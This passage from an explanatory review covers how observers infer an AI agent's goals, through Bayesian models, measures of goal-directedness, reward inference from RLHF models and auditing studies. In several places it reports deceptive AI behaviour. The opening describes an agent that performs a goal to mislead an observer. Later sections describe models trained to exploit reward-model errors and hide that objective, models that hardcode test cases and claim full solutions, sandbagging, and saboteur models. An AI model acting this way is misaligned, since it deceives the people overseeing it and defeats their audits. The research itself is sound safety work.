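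The proof doesn't apply to an agent that wants the observer to be wrong. More generally, an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Suppose a coding agent, the performer, wants to appear to have goal W, and on each task applies Ho and colleagues' formula with W in place of its real goal. With β = 1 and α = 4, the performer repairs the program 98 per cent of the time, while a sincere agent, which really has goal W, does so 73 per cent of the time. A log of eight repairs out of eight is then about 11 times as probable from the performer as from the sincere agent, while a log of six repairs and two edits is 38 times as probable from the sincere agent. An observer who hadn't considered that the agent might be performing would treat the perfect log as the strongest possible evidence for W.

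## Whether the agent has a stable goal to infer

Every calculation so far has assumed that the coding agent has a goal, but it may not have one. Perhaps it repairs about three programs in four because programmers did so in its training text, and would keep repairing the same proportion even if working programs and passing tests were both useless. An observer using Bayes' rule would still divide all the probability among the goals on their list. Whether this would be a mistake depends on what it means to have a goal, which philosophers disagree about.

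### A goal as whatever predicts the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if people can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with that goal. He called this the intentional stance. Bellot and colleagues illustrate it with a bear, which hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce. People can use this belief to guess how bears will respond to a warmer climate without first finding it in the bear's brain.

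The best argument for this view is that people already predict one another successfully without examining anyone's brain. But several goals can fit the same record and predict different actions in a new situation. For example, the goal of a working program (W) and the goal of the reviewer's approval (R) predict different actions once reviews stop. A supporter can reply that the real goal is the one that would predict all the agent's behaviour, including what it has not done yet. That reply is consistent, but the observer has only the record and may be unable to tell which goal that is.

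Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because it describes how well a model fits a system and not a property of the system alone. They ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Experiments can answer some of these questions, for example by swapping the cheese for bread and seeing whether the mouse still runs, but they can't settle how specifically to describe the goal.

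### A goal as a structure inside the agent

Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, have argued that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. Two systems can act alike for different reasons, and those reasons affect what each does when circumstances change. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury can pursue both goals at once. A coding agent that represented W could change its behaviour as soon as it learned that a test was wrong.

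*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model with public weights, represents the next step of a task before it starts writing the code for it. The researchers gave the model prompts listing two to four steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output indicated the next step. When they took this output three tokens before the code for a step began and fed it into a separate run, the model described that step correctly about 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted output from a Python task into an unfinished C++ program, the model wrote at least part of the same operation in C++ about 87 per cent of the time. The heads' output therefore represents the operation to perform rather than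 the particular code for it, and it influences what the model does.

The prompt had specified these steps, however, and nobody has located W or passing tests (T) in this way. The model also cannot carry a state forward through a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly rereads the task in the prompt and compares it with the code written so far to work out what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the prompt halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step. If larger goals work in the same way, an agent's goal may be only as stable as the text it reads.

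Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have any standard internal form. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the weights could not tell which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against internal goals, because two networks can do the same computation with their units in a different order, which rearranges the weights. Their better argument is about a mouse that learns to look for something yellow. The mouse reliably finds cheese but represents only the colour, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head.

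### Habits tied to a context

Some systems may have only habits triggered by particular situations, rather than goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) explains how psychologists distinguish the two. Goal-directed behaviour is chosen for its outcome, while a habit runs automatically and responds little to what the outcome is worth. *AgentHabit* (2026) accordingly profiles AI agents by tendencies that recur across tasks, such as how thoroughly they check their work, rather than by their values.

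The best evidence for this view comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They fitted a single ranking for each model and type of outcome, and these rankings predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won a competition. Blind judges preferred the entry written for a high-ranked outcome to the one written for a low-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of pairs, which is no better than chance. Entries written after the models were urged to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models were capable of better work.

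Someone who thinks the models have goals could reply that they had no reason to believe the sponsor was real, or that a preference can guide choices without affecting effort. The outcome also made a difference when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, since the models' entries then won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. But avoiding harm could itself be a trained habit. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a preference ranking inferred from one kind of choice drives everything else a model does.

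### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the question into a Bayesian comparison. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. The observer averages the likelihood over all the devices under consideration, does the same for the agents, and starts with even odds between the two groups:

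P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is an average likelihood, weighted by the prior within its group.

A goal is a poor explanation of a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A goal is a useful explanation of a network that plays Go well, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the list of weights is enormous.

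Orseau and colleagues tested the comparison on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. The agents on their list head for a balloon, while the devices react only to their last move and what is directly in front of them. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a more probable path, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of e.

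| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The result for the path that switches balloons depends on allowing an agent's goal to change. If the goal is fixed, the figure for the agent explanation rises to 92.1 and the comparison clearly favours the device. An observer who assumes a stable goal can therefore fail to recognise an agent whose goals change. The comparison also allows only two explanations, agent or device, so it gives the random path a 92 per cent probability of being a device even though neither explanation fits it well.

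The result also depends on which devices the observer allows. If every possible computer program counts as a device, some devices contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a somewhat longer description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, which gives this way of describing an agent a larger penalty.

### The coding agent as a device

The same comparison works for the log of six repairs and two edits. Suppose that a device repairs the program with a fixed probability p on every hard task, whatever the consequences, and that the observer considers every value of p equally likely. The device's marginal likelihood, its average over all these values, is

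∫₀¹ p⁶ (1 − p)² dp = 1/252 ≈ 0.0040

W and T keep their earlier likelihoods, with β = 1.

| Explanation | Probability of the log | Posterior with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Working program (W) | 0.0110 | 0.73 |
| Device | 0.0040 | 0.26 |
| Passing tests (T) | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

Adding the device lowers P(W) from 0.98 to 0.73. If the observer gives the device half the prior, as Orseau and colleagues do, and gives W and T a quarter each, P(W) is 0.58.

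A device with p = 0.75 would fit the log slightly better than W does. The device comes out less probable than W because its prior is spread over every rate from 0 to 1, while W with β = 1 has a fixed repair rate of 0.73, close to the observed rate. But Orseau and colleagues don't fix an agent's error rate in advance. With a uniform prior on that rate from 0 to 1, the log has a probability of 1/252 under W, T and the device alike, and each ends up with a posterior probability of a third.

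That prior includes agents that usually choose what they like least. If the observer allows only error rates below one half, the probability of W rises to 0.61 and that of T falls to 0.06, but the probability of the device stays at exactly a third. No log of such tasks would change it, because W covers repair rates above one half, T covers those below, and the device covers both ranges.

As with W and R, a different kind of task can help. Suppose that in eight more tasks the program is correct and the test is wrong. Editing the test is now better by 1 unit under W, as it still is under T. If the agent edits the test in six tasks and the program in two, P(W) rises to 0.95 with β = 1 and equal priors. The device fits these results poorly because it predicts the same repair rate in both batches.

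Someone who favours an explanation based on habits can give the device a separate rate for each kind of task, which makes P(W) 0.87. They can always add another context, but each one introduces an unknown rate and spreads the device's predictions over more possible behaviours. W, by contrast, predicts the change of behaviour from a single assumption. This difference is the best Bayesian argument for attributing a goal to the agent, and it requires a log with varied tasks.

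In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to detect agents without listing goals and devices. Their system starts from the network of an agent trained to collect food, which serves as a rough template for how agents behave. In their test, the system observed a different agent heading for the edge of a grid while a decoy wandered at random. It learned to imitate the real agent and performed nearly as well after 35 rounds of training. A decoy with regular habits, such as running in circles, would have been a harder test.

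### How much a posited goal helps to predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, develop Dennett's idea into a number. They posit a utility function U (a reward function, in the terms used above), predict the system's actions with the Boltzmann rule, and compare these predictions with random guessing:

MEG(U) = max over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

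Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. If a mouse can go in two directions and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one such choice. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the measure uses the best β. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

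For the coding agent and W, the score is 0.13 per task, or 1.05 over eight tasks, so W with the best β makes the log about 2.8 times as probable as random choice does. T has exactly the same score because β can be negative. A device that repaired three quarters of programs out of habit would also score the same, because the measure compares W only with random choice.

MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching a goal region in a windy grid with a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the same policies, the score stayed between 32 and 35. These policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted them better than the reward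 they were designed for.

The score also depends on what the utility function may refer to. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. They also note that two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early difference leads them into different situations.

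### Willingness and capability

An agent can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't fully try. Everitt and colleagues separate the two with the ratio

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to pick two blocks from a set and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement is noisy, so it helps to measure every block several times. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair averages 17.5. A model that could always identify the tallest pair but averaged 17 would score 0.8. Everitt and colleagues worked out what a model can do by first asking it only to estimate a block's height, then simulating the towers it would build with errors of that size.

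Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not up to its full ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

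The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, and mostly also in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence for a stable trait, although all the tasks involved blocks. The method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks. If a model doesn't try hard on those either, the method underestimates its capability and overestimates its willingness. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may have stopped measuring blocks to pursue that goal instead.

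### An agent in a grid, from outside and inside

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of one agent. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, move through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before each move. For each of 30 combinations of grid size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

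The share of the agent's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. It was 100 per cent on grids with no inner walls and 67 per cent in mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent seemed to respond to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

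The agent's behaviour around keys was an exception. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that the agent values keys, but the behaviour may be a habit from its training text.

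They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area, on average within two squares even on the largest grids, but it located walls imprecisely. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 per cent, perhaps because the model's activity by then related more to the next move than to the map.

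Arghal and colleagues used the reconstructed maps to test whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it "believed". On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Such moves may be sensible attempts to reach the goal with a poor map. But some would match by chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards a given square. Overall, the real grid explained the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed maps did.

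Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better using the model's activity from before the reasoning, but it still got all of the first five right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model therefore seems to have a rough plan several moves ahead, which reasoning makes more precise about the next move but less precise about later ones.

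Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone can't show how goal-directed an agent is, and that researchers also need to examine its internal representations. Their best evidence is the agent's mistakes, since the same wrong move can come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid or from not pursuing the goal. Their evidence about the internal representations is incomplete. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When they replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, its choices changed only if they made the replacement in every layer at once. The prompt also told the agent where to go, so the study examines how it pursued an assigned goal, not whether it had one of its own.

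## Recovering a training objective from a language model's text

The agent in the grid got its goal from its prompt. Language models may also get goals from training, and researchers have tried to infer these from the models' text. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict how people would judge a text, and training then adjusts the language model so that its text scores higher. A researcher who trains a model this way on a known reward can check whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers it. If it does, the researcher has identified the reward used in training, which isn't always what the model pursues afterward.

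### Rewards inferred from detoxified models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the training objective of two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used RLHF to make the models' text less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then used IRL to search for a reward function that scores the trained model's text above the original model's. The function is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a text inside the original model, and the search adjusts only the weights. The penalty is steeper when the original model's text gets the higher score.

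On 500 labelled sentences, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from harmless text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. This was slightly better than the classifier that supplied the true reward during training. A recovered reward can only be more accurate than the true reward if the two differ, so these results show that the method found something about toxicity, but not that it recovered the true reward.

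The search made 60 passes through the data and produced a reward function after each. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues compare eight of these functions that classified text about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The model was trained with a single classifier, so this variety is better explained by the data fitting more than one reward function. Joselowitz and colleagues instead regard it as a strength, because it might reflect the range of human preferences. The 60 functions are not a posterior, because they have no probabilities assigned to them.

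Joselowitz and colleagues then used recovered rewards to retrain the original models. For the smaller model, RLHF with the classifier had cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent, and the recovered reward cut it to 6.2 per cent. The larger model is a weaker test because the classifier had only cut that probability from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, which left little for the recovered reward to reproduce.

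### The Alignment Auditor step by step

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) estimate a posterior distribution over rewards instead of a single best reward. They start with a baseline model and an "expert", which is the same model after RLHF has made it less toxic. Both models continue the same prompts for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so each prompt yields a pair of texts, o⁺ from the expert and o⁻ from the baseline.

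The method represents each text o by a list of features φ(o), the average of a language model's internal states over the text. These features stay fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(o). The observer has to infer the weights θ. For the likelihood, Bou and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

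They fix α, which plays the part of β, in advance.

Neither model chose between the two texts, since each wrote only one of them. The formula can still be justified from the way RLHF works, although the paper does not make this argument. RLHF penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. If λ is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of training is

π_expert(o) ∝ π_baseline(o) × exp(R(o)/λ)

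Suppose an observer sees the two texts and has to guess which one the expert wrote. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of o⁺ are exp([R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]/λ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with α = 1/λ. The likelihood is therefore reasonable if training started from the baseline and got close to its ideal result.

The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight, choosing the means and variances that maximise

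average log-likelihood under q − KL(q ‖ prior)

where q is the approximate posterior. They split the data into five equal parts and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round they compute the log-determinant, which here is the sum of log σᵢ² over all the weights, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i. It falls as the bell curves narrow. Finally, they retrain the baseline using the average inferred reward.

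They tested the method on several models trained to avoid toxic text, and on two trained to be helpful. The table gives the results for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's text gets the higher reward | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
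| AUC, single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the predictions are right. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. An accuracy of 0.75 on pairs is better than it sounds, because the baselines often write harmless text too, and in those cases even the true reward may not score the expert's version higher. The inferred reward was worse at identifying helpful text than toxic text, and using a larger model barely helped.

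Retraining is the most demanding test in the paper, because it pushes the model toward whatever text scores highest, including kinds that never appeared in the pairs. With the reward from the first round, the 1B model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. The later rewards are therefore useful for reducing toxicity, but this doesn't show that they match the classifier, because many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

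### What the calibration figures measure

Bou and colleagues call the resulting objective "well-calibrated", but there are reasons to doubt that this applies to their posterior over rewards. The objections below are inferred from the paper's equations and figures, not taken from published findings.

The calibration figures are for predictions of which text is preferred, or whether a text is good. They don't test how often credible regions contain the true reward. Suppose one feature responds to swearing and another to insults, and the two always have the same value in the data. The data then determine only the sum of their weights. Every way of dividing that sum predicts the same preferences, so the predictions can be perfectly calibrated while the inferred weights are badly wrong.

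Using a separate bell curve for each weight hides this ambiguity. Suppose both weights start with a standard deviation of 1, and the data determine their sum to within about 0.1. The exact posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no observable effect. The approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, so the log-determinant of its covariance falls as if the data had determined both weights.

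The calibration figures may not describe the posterior's own predictions. Bou and colleagues say that they used Platt scaling, which adjusts a model's scores with a curve fitted to labelled examples so that the resulting probabilities match the observed frequencies. This seems to have affected the published figures. For the 1B toxicity model, 24.8 per cent of pairs were ranked the wrong way round. In each of those pairs, the correct answer must have had a probability below 0.5, so the squared error was more than 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared error over all pairs, so these pairs alone should push it above 0.06, but the paper reports 0.053. Under the usual definitions, the accuracy and the Brier score can't both come from the same probabilities. If the difference is due to scaling, the low calibration error is partly a result of it.

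### One batch or five rounds

On the 1B model, one round of inference gave a log-determinant of −196 and five rounds gave −897. Bou and colleagues conclude that updating in rounds effectively eliminates the ambiguity about the reward. But exact Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every pair, so it gives the same posterior whether the pairs are processed in one batch or five. If both runs used the same data, the difference must come from the approximation.

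The paper doesn't specify which data the single-round run used. Elsewhere, it discusses single-round inference using results from the first of the five rounds, which used only a fifth of the data. A rough calculation suggests that having this much less data could explain most of the gap. Each of the 1B model's internal states has 2,048 numbers, so there are probably 2,048 weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, a log-determinant of −196 means one round cut the typical variance to 0.91, or raised its inverse from 1 to 1.10. Five equally informative rounds would raise the inverse to 1.50, which gives a log-determinant of about −830.

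If both runs did use all the data, the number of optimisation steps is a likely explanation. The five rounds had 3,000 steps each, while the single run had 3,000 in total and may have stopped before the bell curves finished narrowing. Running one batch for 15,000 steps would test this.

The drop is also less dramatic than it looks, because spread over 2,048 weights it makes the typical standard deviation about 16 per cent smaller. The 8B model's posterior has narrowed even less per weight than the 1B model's, assuming the same prior, because its log-determinant of −1,285 is spread over 4,096 weights, one for each number in the model's internal states. This undermines Bou and colleagues' interpretation of that log-determinant as a sign that the 8B model's reward is easier to identify.

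Bou and colleagues also treat a widening posterior as a warning that the model may be wrong. But a posterior can narrow in every round even when the model is wrong, as it did for the observer who didn't know about the coding agent's habit of editing tests.

### Uncertainty about unfamiliar text

An auditor would also like to know when an inferred reward can't be trusted. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some texts and compared three signals for detecting them. The toxicity classifier's score had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.58, little better than guessing. The average inferred reward reached about 0.63 to 0.70, and the posterior variance of the reward reached 0.86 to 0.88. This variance also correlated at 0.989 with a measure of each text's distance from the training data.

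For a linear reward, that correlation is largely built in. With a separate bell curve for each weight, the variance is

Var[R(o)] = Σᵢ σᵢ² φᵢ(o)²

Bou and colleagues standardise the features so that each averages zero over the training texts. The formula therefore gives a large variance to any text whose features are far from average, whatever the model was trained to do. Swapping the expert's texts with the baseline's would reverse the inferred reward but leave every variance the same. The variance is a useful warning that a text is unusual, but it is not evidence that the inferred goal is right. A simple measure of distance might have detected the markers as well.

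Bou and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. A linear reward may be too simple for complex behaviour, and poor features can hide what the model is pursuing. Their "true" reward was a classifier used as a proxy for human judgement, and their language models were small or medium-sized. They suggest trying non-linear rewards and priors that favour a few important features.

### A model with a planted objective

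In both studies, the researchers knew they were looking for toxicity or helpfulness, but an auditor may not know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting an objective in a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and asking four teams to find it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors. The intended objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. To check that the model hadn't just learned 47 separate habits, they tested it on the other five errors and on new ones described in a prompt, and it exploited those too. This is better evidence that the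 model learned the intended objective than the training reward alone, although it is still evidence from behaviour. Further training taught the model not to admit the objective when questioned.

| Team | Access | Time until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 |
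| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after more than 14 hours | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature led them to the invented documents, which made up 0.01 per cent of the training data they had received. Team 3 never looked inside the model. It began the model's answers with phrases about a hidden scratchpad, noticed repeated references to reward models in the output, and found the documents while searching the training data. The comparison is therefore better evidence that access to training data helps than that access to internals does.

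Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. The model could describe all 52 errors if someone asked about the fictional Oxford study that had catalogued them, but Team 4 didn't know to ask about it. The team also couldn't rule out that training had rewarded each odd behaviour separately. In Bayesian terms, it was hard to include the right goal among the hypotheses and hard to distinguish it from a collection of habits.

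The study had only four teams, and their skills differed, so it doesn't support firm conclusions about methods. Marks and colleagues also point out that the documents stated the key facts explicitly, which made the task easier for anyone with the data. An objective that emerged gradually from ordinary training might not be spelled out in the training data.

### Audits across many models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using several training methods, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

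The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined internal activity helped on some models but did worse than the best conversational tools. For the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

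One of the planted behaviours resembles the coding agent's goal of passing tests. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that works only for the test cases and presents it as a full solution. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigating agent relevant evidence by highlighting features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent did not think of the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

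An audit's result therefore depends partly on how much the auditor knows beforehand. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests auditors with five levels of prior knowledge on models that have a planted loyalty to a particular party. At the lowest level, the auditors know only that models can have hidden objectives. Auditors can also fail when they know what kind of behaviour to look for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), they could not reliably identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming.

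In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a human auditor to judge whether each of five versions of Claude was a saboteur, and to give a probability. They had trained three of the versions to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated system generated about 2,100 test conversations, and the auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor judged all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97 per cent and each harmless version a probability below 50 per cent.

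The automated system identified only one saboteur on its own. It usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged the scores over thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

The audit sorted these five models well, but it is a weak test of the stated probabilities. If claims an auditor made with 97 per cent confidence were right only 80 per cent of the time, three such claims would still all be correct about half the time.

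## Inferring preferences and decision errors from language models' choices

Some researchers treat a language model like a participant in an experiment, instead of searching it for a planted objective. They give it many choices to make, then fit a small statistical model to those choices, in which some parameters describe preferences and others describe errors.

The simplest model has one parameter for preferences and one for decision errors. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) values an option at its expected return minus r times its risk, where r is the language model's aversion to risk. A second parameter, the scale, serves as β in the Boltzmann rule. Researchers can estimate both from the same choices. If one option has one more unit of risk than another, the language model picks each half the time when the riskier option's expected return is higher by r. The scale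 determines how sharply its choices change around that point. Every language model in the study was averse to risk. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the largest scale, 1.482, so adding one unit to an option's value at the point of indifference raises the probability that it picks that option from 50 to 81 per cent. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses four parameters, for attitude to risk, dislike of losses, distorted probabilities and decisiveness, and applies the same models to language models and to 360 people.

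### Money, inequality and the environment

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, come closest to transferring the whole cognitive-modelling approach to AI agents. Their Preference-Behavior Model (PBM) describes a player who shares a game with one partner. If the player earns X tokens in total, the partner earns Y, and the environment gains E units (or loses them, if E is negative), the player values the outcome at

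U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + nE] / 10

Here m is the weight on money, n is the weight on the environment, and the altruism parameter a is the share of m that goes to the partner's money. The player dislikes unequal earnings if q is positive and likes them if q is negative. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens a player receives each round, fixes the unit.

The weights must satisfy m + |q| + n = 1, because otherwise the data could not separate their scale from β. Choices reveal only ratios such as n/m, the number of tokens the player would give up for one unit of environmental benefit. The condition picks one set of weights for each set of ratios. It also means that when one weight rises, at least one other has to fall.

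### Five kinds of error

The PBM allows the player to depart from perfect play in five ways.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, β | How closely choices follow the calculated values | Unlimited |
| Discount factor, δ | Weight on each later round compared with the one before | 1 |
| One-step planning, ω | Share of decisions that ignore later rounds | 0 |
| Repetition, b | Pull towards the previous action, or away from it if negative | 0 |
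| Lapses, ε | Share of decisions made completely at random | 0 |

With 11 possible actions, the probability of an action is

P(action) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11

P_full and P_one both come from the Boltzmann rule, with b added to the exponent for the previous action. P_full uses values calculated through the end of the game, while P_one uses only the current round.

The errors matter because the same action can have several explanations. Suppose each token a player gives away costs the player 0.4 tokens and earns their partner 0.8, and the partner always copies the player's previous gift. A far-sighted selfish player, with δ above 0.5, gives everything until the last round and then nothing, because each gift earns back more in the next round than it costs. A selfish player who never looks ahead gives nothing at all. An altruist with a above one third gives everything in every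 round, so only the last round distinguishes the altruist from the far-sighted selfish player.

Abels and colleagues estimate the preferences and errors together:

P(preferences, errors | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences, errors) × P(preferences) × P(errors)

They can calculate the likelihood without a neural network because the partner follows a known rule and each round contains at most one chance event. They sample the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk like the one Ramachandran and Amir used, with four walks of up to 50,000 recorded steps each. To get the posterior over preferences alone, they keep the preference values from every step and ignore the errors. This averages over all the plausible errors instead of fixing them at one setting.

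The prior treats all combinations of weights alike but favours players who plan well and choose precisely. For example, it puts a 95 per cent probability on β being above 10. So if an unusual preference and an error explain the choices equally well, the posterior will tend to favour the preference.

### Three games and 25 sets of instructions

The players were three language models run on the researchers' own machines: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and in each round the player chose a whole number from 0 to 10. The partner was a simple program whose rule appeared in the prompt, so the player didn't have to guess what it would do.

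In the public goods game, players decide how many tokens to contribute, as in the example above, and contributions either help or harm the environment. In the collective-risk game, players risk losing part of what they kept if their combined contributions fall below a threshold. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios for each game, varying the game's length, the partner's rule, the players' starting money and the environmental stakes.

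They also wrote 24 personas in ordinary language, such as one that cares only about its own earnings and one that cares equally about its own earnings and the environment. Every persona has target values for the parameters except one that is indifferent to everything. A control condition had no persona. They fitted each combination of game, language model and condition separately, for a total of 225 fits.

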